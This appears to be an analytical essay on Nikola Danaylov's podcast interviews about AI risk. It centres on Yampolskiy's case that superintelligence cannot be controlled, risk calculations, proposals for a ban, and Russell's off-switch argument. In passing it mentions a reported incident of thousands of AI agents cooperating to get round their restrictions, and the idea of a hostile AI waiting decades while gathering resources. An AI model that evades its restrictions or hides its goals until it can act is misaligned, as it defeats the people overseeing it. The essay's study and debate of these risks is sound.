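Six weeks before the third interview came out, Yampolskiy told the Future of Life Institute that he was still trying to find out whether there was any solution to the control problem, by which he means how people can stay safely in charge of a machine more intelligent than they are. But he expected trouble, and Danaylov (2018) says in *Roman Yampolskiy on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* that they discussed why progress can at best make AI "safer" rather than "safe".

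Yampolskiy's reasons come from computer security. A patch that closes one hole in a program often opens another, and two systems that are safe separately may not be safe together. In his experience, AI safety is like a fractal, because each solution contains more problems. Engineers can prove that the software for a Mars mission matches its design, but this requires a fixed program and a clear idea of what it should do. They have neither for a system that keeps learning and rewriting itself. Another AI could check the system, but that AI would need to be checked too.

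These are good reasons to expect that nobody will ever prove a general AI perfectly safe, but they don't show how dangerous an imperfect one would be. Airliners have become safer without becoming perfectly safe, and people still board them. Yampolskiy (2020) replies in *On Controllability of AI* that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where humanity's existence is at stake. Taken literally, this would rule out even a system that cured cancer but had a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster, which most people would accept.

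Danaylov also lists the possibility of an AI event like the attacks of 11 September 2001. Yampolskiy had been collecting examples of AI failures, and by 2018 he had 50 or 60, including Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to make racist remarks, and a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. He concluded from them that a system designed to do something will sooner or later fail to do it, and the harm depends on what the system was in charge of. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) predicts that such failures will become steadily more frequent and more serious.

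Yampolskiy came to expect that an AI disaster would not bring in the restrictions he wants, even one as deadly as the attacks of 2001, which killed about 3,000 people and changed security policy in much of the world. He told Fridman that accidents work "like vaccines", because after twelve people die, everyone else is still here and the research continues with less fear. Fridman thought the reaction would depend on how people died, since deliberate killing by an AI would alarm people more than a rise in crashes. There is some evidence for both views. In September 2026, on Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy discussed a recent incident in which, by his account, thousands of AI agents had worked together for four months to get round their restrictions. He was annoyed that it hadn't frightened people into stopping, but he also mentioned that the American government had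 banned a few models and that heads of leading laboratories had said they might be open to a pause.

The AI emergency task force on Danaylov's 2018 list would presumably respond to events of this kind, though he doesn't record who would belong to it or what it could do. It might help after an accident that most people survived, but it couldn't help after an extinction.

"Human and artificial stupidity" is also on the list. Yampolskiy had told the Future of Life Institute that a machine must match a person's stupidity as well as their intelligence to pass a full Turing test, in which it has to convince a judge that it is human. It would have to make human mistakes and be slow at arithmetic, which requires an accurate model of an average person. This is hard to reconcile with what he calls the "singularity paradox", the fear that superintelligent machines will be too dumb to have common sense.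 His example is a machine that gives everyone lobotomies when told to make them happy. A machine with a good model of people would predict that they don't want this, so the danger would lie in its goals, as in Barrat's cancer example.

The interview also promoted *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, a collection of about 500 pages by many researchers in the field, which Yampolskiy had edited. He was still encouraging others to look for solutions he suspected might not exist.

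### Why he thinks one failure would be enough

Soon afterwards, in the 2020 paper, Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He told Clearer Thinking in 2021 that he had started out believing control was possible, but that every part of a solution he examined was impossible or very likely impossible. By 2024 he was comparing safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and calling it a "perpetual safety machine".

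He reasons that the more capable an AI is, the more damage it can do. A chess program that fails loses a game, but a system able to affect all of humanity could harm all of humanity. Humanity can't be replaced the way a stolen credit card can, so a superintelligence must never fail in that way even once. Meanwhile it would go on learning, changing its own code and dealing with people who want to misuse it, so earlier tests would be little help in predicting its later behaviour. He told Fridman that more effort might make it 99.9 per cent reliable but never 100, and that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years would eventually get one wrong.

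Even a small yearly risk of disaster makes disaster nearly certain over a long enough period. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a superintelligence has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any given year. The chance of escaping disaster is 0.99 for one year, 0.99¹⁰⁰ (about 37 per cent) for 100 years, and less than 1 per cent for 500 years.

The calculation assumes that the risk is constant and that each year is independent of the others, but neither has to be true. Most people would take 50 years of good behavior as evidence that a system was safer than they had feared, but Yampolskiy would not, because he thinks a hostile system might wait for decades while it gathered resources.

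The risk could also fall as methods improve. Stephen McAleese argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) that this is likely, because researchers will learn more about making AI do what people intend. He estimates that each year of this research removes about one percentage point of risk, so an initial risk of 50 per cent would take about 50 years to eliminate. His estimate is for the overall risk from creating advanced AI, not a yearly risk, but letting the yearly risk change over time also alters the calculation above considerably. If the yearly risk started at 1 per cent and shrank by a tenth each year, the chance of never having a disaster would be about 90 per cent, even though the risk would never reach zero. If it started at 1 per cent and grew by 2 per cent of its value each year, the chance of getting through a century would be only about 4 per cent.

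Yampolskiy's argument that safety can never reach 100 per cent therefore doesn't establish that disaster is certain. He also has to show that the risk won't shrink fast enough. He has a case for this, because capabilities are growing too. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, points out that safety would have to improve faster than the danger increases. Whether it does is unknown. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes in its calculations that a year of safety research cuts all later danger by nearly two-thirds. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), nobody has measured the real figure, though Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes that safety researchers get much more done with current AI than they used to.

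Fridman had a different objection, that most errors aren't catastrophes. He said that making a chatbot misbehave is a long way from killing billions of people, and he expected progress to be gradual enough for engineers to see new dangers coming and build defences. Yampolskiy agreed that defenders could keep up for a while, but said the gap in intelligence would eventually be too wide, and an attacker needs to find only one hole. That applies to a superintelligence only if its goals lead it to attack, so his case depends much more on those goals than on the number of bugs in its code.

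### From a pause to a permanent ban

In 2024 Yampolskiy argued that developers should pause until they could explain, predict and control what they were building. If that proved impossible, the pause would become a permanent ban. By September 2026 he no longer made the ban conditional, telling The Great Simplification that "a pause is not enough" and "it has to be a permanent ban."

Yampolskiy would ban only general superintelligence. He wants people to keep building narrow tools, such as a system that only predicts how proteins fold, and he thinks these could provide most of the benefits. He also expects machines to begin improving themselves in earnest around 2027, so he thinks there is little time left to agree on a ban.

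The media often report that he puts the chance of extinction above 99 per cent. He told Hagens that the number expresses his belief that control is impossible, rather than a measurement, just as anyone would give zero as the chance of building a perpetual motion machine. But a well-tested physical law rules out perpetual motion, and no such law rules out a controllable superintelligence. Yampolskiy has co-written a survey of about 50 impossibility results from various fields, and he told Fridman that these "may or may not be relevant". In the 2020 paper he quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, that anyone who calls safe AI impossible is making a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute.

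A person could support a ban without accepting the impossibility claim if they thought that the risk is high, that nobody knows how to lower it and that narrow tools are nearly as useful. But a permanent ban must also never fail, and Yampolskiy has given reasons to think it would. In 2024 he told Fridman that a pause in one country leaves others free to continue, and that once a desktop computer is powerful enough, "any kid in the garage" could train a dangerous model. If a ban had a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, it too would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Still, a ban that broke down after 60 years would have given people that much longer to work on control.

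## How did Danaylov question these guests, and what recurred?

Yampolskiy's first interview covered two earlier guests, de Garis and Marvin Minsky, and Minsky's episode had come out only a month before. Danaylov often carried an argument from one guest to the next like this. He also kept asking when advanced AI would arrive, how fast it would improve, and whether people would survive it. The best evidence of how hard he pressed his guests comes from the few episodes that he or a guest wrote about afterwards.

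### Lives first, then other people's doubts

The lists usually begin with the guest's life. Muehlhauser's starts with his childhood as a pastor's son in Minnesota and his later move to atheism. The list for *Marvin Minsky on AI* (Danaylov, 2013) starts with how Minsky got from biology and mathematics to AI. Armstrong's opens with his move from hard science to futurism.

Starting with a guest's biography could make Danaylov's later questions sharper. He raised with Muehlhauser the common charge that the singularity is a "religion for geeks", which was awkward for Muehlhauser because he had already left one religion. He also brought up the criticism that Muehlhauser had no university degree. But Danaylov's favourite quotation from the interview is Muehlhauser's statement that superhuman AI will be disastrous "by default", followed by a request for donations to organisations working on the problem.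 Danaylov printed the request without comment, although Muehlhauser ran one of those organisations.

Danaylov also regularly discussed definitions with his guests. He discussed the proper definition of artificial intelligence with Stuart Russell, and the Turing test with Minsky, who called it "a joke", according to Singularity Weblog.

Danaylov also used one guest's doubts to question another. The linguist Noam Chomsky told him in 2013 that Deep Blue and Watson were little more than PR. Danaylov interviewed Jaan Tallinn in April 2016, a month after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. He brought up Chomsky's and Minsky's doubts that anyone was making progress towards AGI, and asked how AlphaGo differed from Deep Blue and Watson. AlphaGo had learned much of its skill by playing against itself, whereas Deep Blue depended heavily on rules that its engineers had written.

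Danaylov describes his approach in a 2026 interview, Philosophy Portal's *The Technological Singularity as Story*. He wants to get as close to the source of an idea as he can, and he compares himself to the host of a Greek drinking party whose guests go home with better ideas than they came with. He prepares by reading. He read the physicist Lawrence Krauss's book in full before interviewing him, and he has read all four of Ada Palmer's very long novels. He turned on a webcam after the first one or two interviews because it helped him see how guests reacted.

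In *Why I Call Myself Socrates*, Danaylov (2015) presents himself as a less comfortable host, a gadfly and a contrarian. He says he has turned down advertising and corporate sponsorship to do things his own way. The essay is about his temperament and contains little about how he questions people. He told Philosophy Portal that the nickname began as an insult from fellow soldiers in the Bulgarian army, who thought he asked too many questions.

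Danaylov is frank about his failures. He told Philosophy Portal that he often cringes at his early interviews, that he thinks he made two or three hundred mistakes in each, and that he has recorded five or six interviews he never published. In *Noam Chomsky on AI* (Danaylov, 2013), he admits that he was nervous throughout the rushed half-hour interview and "messed up" some of his questions. He can also be easily impressed. When Jad Tarifi of Integral AI presented what Singularity Weblog calls a breakthrough towards AGI, Danaylov wrote that Tarifi's plan for aligning it was so bold that he "couldn't stop saying 'Wow.'" He may still have questioned the plan, but a gadfly would usually sound more critical.

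### The argument with Robin Hanson

The economist Robin Hanson has tried to work out what society would be like if people could copy human minds into computers. Danaylov says in *Robin Hanson* (Danaylov, 2013) that he "struggled to keep up" in their first interview, partly because he hadn't studied economics for over a decade. Less than three weeks later, he posted a second interview, for which he had read a draft of Hanson's book.

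This time Danaylov attacked his guest's ideas, and in *Robin Hanson (part 2): Social Science or Extremist Politics in Disguise?!* (Danaylov, 2013) he calls the interview "by far the most vigorous debate ever" on the show. He objected to the draft's claims that some ems would run 1,000 times faster than others and have 1,000 times as many votes, that private firms would take over law and punishment, and that ems who couldn't pay for their storage would be deleted or replaced by an earlier backup. He compared this treatment of ems who couldn't pay to shooting a tenant for missing the rent. He thought the draft was libertarian politics passed off as social science. He also quoted Hanson's 2007 warning that people who think they are dealing with their biases are not.

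Hanson said that the Third Reich "will be a democracy by now", apparently meaning that it would have become one if it had survived. Danaylov found this abhorrent, though he acknowledged that Hanson had said it in the middle of an argument.

Hanson responded in a blog post, *Is Social Science Extremist?*. As he understood it, Danaylov argued that nobody can predict the future of societies better than chance, because it depends on billions of free choices influenced by ethics. If that was the argument, it was a bad one, because insurers can predict fairly well how many drivers will crash without knowing which ones.

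Danaylov's written complaint is different. He says that social science can't justify policies that are really ethical and political. This is reasonable, but it is an objection to Hanson only if Hanson was recommending the em society, and Hanson says he was forecasting it. They were partly arguing about different things, and asking Hanson early on whether he wanted this to happen might have shortened the argument.

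In one of the few outside assessments of Danaylov as an interviewer, Hanson suspects that he accepts idealistic forecasts and objects to cynical ones. But Hanson admits he hadn't watched any of the other interviews, about 90 at that point, and at least one doesn't fit that pattern. Eight months earlier, Danaylov had posted his conversation with de Garis, who predicted billions of deaths and whom he had long wanted on the show. However, de Garis treated his own prediction as a horror, while Hanson described the deletion of ems more calmly, and Danaylov may have taken the calm for approval.

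Danaylov continued to disagree with Hanson. *Physicist Max Tegmark on Life 3.0* (Danaylov, 2018) includes ems and "the inevitability of our future" among its subjects, and its page links to the second Hanson interview. In Lifeboat Foundation's *Robin Hanson (part 2)*, thirteen years after the debate, Danaylov still thinks economic language hides choices that aren't economic.

### Timing, take-off, control and survival

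The guests disagreed most about timing. Muehlhauser expected superhuman AI this century. In the quotation Danaylov chose from their interview, Chomsky argues that a program is a theory written in a notation a machine can run, and that people should judge it like any other theory, by whether it gives insight. He thinks programs such as Watson give none, and that a theory of "being smart" is "eons away". He may be right about the theory, but developers have since trained very capable systems without one, so his argument is a poor guide to when superhuman AI will arrive.

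Minsky thought that progress had stalled, and 33rd Square's *Marvin Minsky Calls the Turing Test a Joke* (2013) reports that he blamed a lack of jobs for bright young researchers. A job shortage is much easier to fix than a missing theory of intelligence, and technology companies soon began hiring AI researchers in large numbers.

Armstrong and Danaylov discussed why experts are "all over the map". In 2015, Danaylov said on another podcast that opinions sometimes cluster by academic discipline. Listeners should therefore be less impressed by a single expert's confidence, since it may reflect the expert's training as much as the evidence.

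Danaylov lists the speed of take-off as a subject with de Garis, Yampolskiy, Omohundro and Tallinn. He had to discuss it himself in *Socrates Gets Interviewed on the Futurology Podcast* (Danaylov, 2013). He raised humanity's chances of survival with Muehlhauser, de Garis, Armstrong and Tallinn, but none of the four pages gives a number. In the part of his answer that Danaylov quotes, Armstrong says the future will "probably" be wonderful if existential risks don't kill us first. He sounds much more cheerful than Muehlhauser, but their statements are compatible, because Armstrong is describing what happens if people avoid disaster and Muehlhauser what happens if nobody tries to.

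On control, Danaylov lists "provably safe mathematical systems" for both Omohundro and Russell, more than four years apart. *Stuart Russell on Artificial Intelligence* (Danaylov, 2018) also includes the "King Midas problem". Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then couldn't eat. A machine that pursues exactly the goal its designers specified could cause similar trouble.

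The page mentions Russell's "3 Laws" without stating them. They are presumably the three principles from his TED talk the year before: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what these are, and it learns about them from what people do. The uncertainty gives a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine estimates a 60 per cent chance that its plan will do its owner 10 points of good and a 40 per cent chance that it will do 10 points of harm. Going ahead scores 2 on average. If the owner knows which it is and can stop a harmful plan, the average rises to 6, so the machine does better by letting the owner decide. Omohundro's chess machine has no such reason, because it is certain about what counts as a good outcome. Russell's approach requires owners who usually know what is good for them and a machine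 that stays uncertain for long enough.

In the table comparing the guests, "Discussed" means that Danaylov lists the subject but not the guest's answer. Many of the other entries, including nearly all those for de Garis, Barrat, Omohundro and Yampolskiy, come from what the guests said or wrote elsewhere, sometimes years later.

| Guest | Timing | Take-off | Control | Survival | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
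| Muehlhauser | This century | | Disaster by default | Discussed | Donate, or work on the technical problems |
| De Garis | War by late this century | Discussed | Doubts that it can last | Discussed | |
| Minsky | Progress has stalled | | | | |
| Yampolskiy | Serious self-improvement from about 2027 | Discussed | Impossible | Extinction very likely | Ban superintelligence |
| Barrat | | | Very doubtful | Pessimistic | International agency and agreed safety rules |
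| Chomsky | "Eons away" | | | | |
| Omohundro | | Discussed | Possible, with proofs at each stage | | Build weak, safe systems first |
| Armstrong | | | Discussed | Wonderful future if we survive | |
| Tallinn | | Discussed | | Discussed | Fund research |
| Tegmark | | | | | |
| Russell | | | Discussed | | Make machines uncertain about human preferences |

Tegmark's row is empty because his page doesn't include an answer to any of these questions. The page's title includes "What We Do Makes a Difference", which is close to Danaylov's own view.

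### How Danaylov's own views changed

Danaylov discovered the singularity around 2006, when he read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* one after the other. He told Philosophy Portal that he was a "total singularity fan" for the next four or five years.

*Top 10 Reasons We Should Fear The Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) starts with extinction, slavery and a world war, and cites de Garis's artilect war a month before de Garis appeared on the show. Danaylov presents these as the most popular fears, not necessarily his own. Three months later he published *Top 10 Reasons We Should NOT Fear The Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012), which promises immortality, abundance and perhaps time travel. The ninth reason on both lists, in almost the same words, is that all matter might eventually become part of a giant computer. The second list also includes Muehlhauser's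 prediction of superhuman AI among the signs of coming abundance, although Muehlhauser had told Danaylov that superhuman AI would be a disaster by default.

The second list concludes that people should fear ignorance and lack of preparation, and try to understand and steer the singularity. Danaylov compares the singularity to flying, which is dangerous for the unprepared but safe for a trained pilot. But flying became safe partly because investigators learned from a century of crashes. In a hard AI take-off, people may not get the chance to learn from the first disaster.

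Danaylov credits the science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder with changing his mind. Schroeder told him on the show to treat the singularity like a camera lens, useful for some pictures but worth changing for others. By June 2015, Danaylov was less convinced that the singularity would happen at all. That November, he gave a talk attacking Singularity University, where he had once studied, for its business model of creating "scarcity to sell abundance".

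He had also decided that "technology is not enough". His motto, printed at the foot of Singularity Weblog, is that technology is only the "how", and that the best "how" will do more damage than good if people get the "why" wrong. He often calls technology a "magnifying mirror" because it enlarges what people already are. Danaylov (2019), in *Technology is a Magnifying Mirror, Not a Crystal Ball*, rejects the idea that technology shows us the future, though the essay opens with a rhyme in which AI becomes smarter than people. Danaylov (2017) lists "why I'm not worried about AI going evil" among the subjects from a 2017 conference in Madrid.

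The mirror metaphor fits de Garis's war and Barrat's military robots, in which people do the harm. It fits Omohundro's chess machine less well, because the machine isn't evil and doesn't reflect any wish by its owner to hurt people. Danaylov came closer to addressing this problem in 2026, when he told Philosophy Portal that AI has to borrow its sense of good and bad from people, and that "the moment we lose control over the context, we are in trouble." He doesn't say how people would keep that control.

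The summary of Danaylov's August 2021 chapter "The AI Story" on his site, Singularity Weblog, says that getting the story right might let people and AI coexist peacefully, while getting it wrong could mean a "Gigawar", the word he had used for de Garis's war in 2012, or even extinction. What appears to be the end of the chapter, on the same site, says that a "multiplicity" is ethically better and safer than a singularity.

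He explained the reasoning to Philosophy Portal with an example from evolution. If there is only one species, one piece of bad luck can end everything, but if there are many, some will survive. This is a good argument against letting one company or one machine control the future. It is weaker where a single failure could kill everybody, because variety then means more chances to fail. If each of 20 independent projects had a 1 per cent chance of releasing something uncontrollable, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 18 per cent.

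Outside reviewers have mostly assessed Danaylov's opinions rather than his interviewing. Mind Matters (2021), a site about natural and artificial intelligence, found "sound wisdom" in his advice to spend less effort on technology and more on improving ourselves. However, Mind Matters' *Danaylov* calls his confidence in superintelligence exaggerated.

Since 2025 he has written more about politics. In one post he accuses big technology companies of lobbying to block AI regulation for ten years. In another he contrasts experts at a safety conference, who called for regulation, with a summit in Paris that pushed for faster development. In 2026 he cancelled his ChatGPT subscription over a deal with the Pentagon.

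In *The Singularity Is a Story, Not a Prison*, Danaylov (2026) explains why he thinks such choices matter. He now calls Kurzweil's version of the singularity "creationism in scientific clothing", because it promises immortality and gives humanity a special place in the universe. In 2012 he had listed a similar charge, "religion for geeks", among "criticisms and misconceptions". He also rejects Silicon Valley's claim that nobody can stop technology. Danaylov, who grew up in communist Bulgaria, points out that the same technology served socialism, democracy and fascism. His example shows that people can choose how to use a technology, but not that they can refuse to build it, as Yampolskiy's ban would require. All three kinds of state built factories, tanks and aircraft as fast as they could.

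These opinions clearly shaped the second Hanson interview, and probably the questions to Tegmark about inevitability. They are harder to find in the other AI-risk interviews, where the topics mostly follow the guest's own work. They show more in his later choice of guests. The science journalist Adam Becker criticised Silicon Valley's promises about AI and immortality. Émile Torres discussed longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading priority today, and called it "one of the risks of the future".
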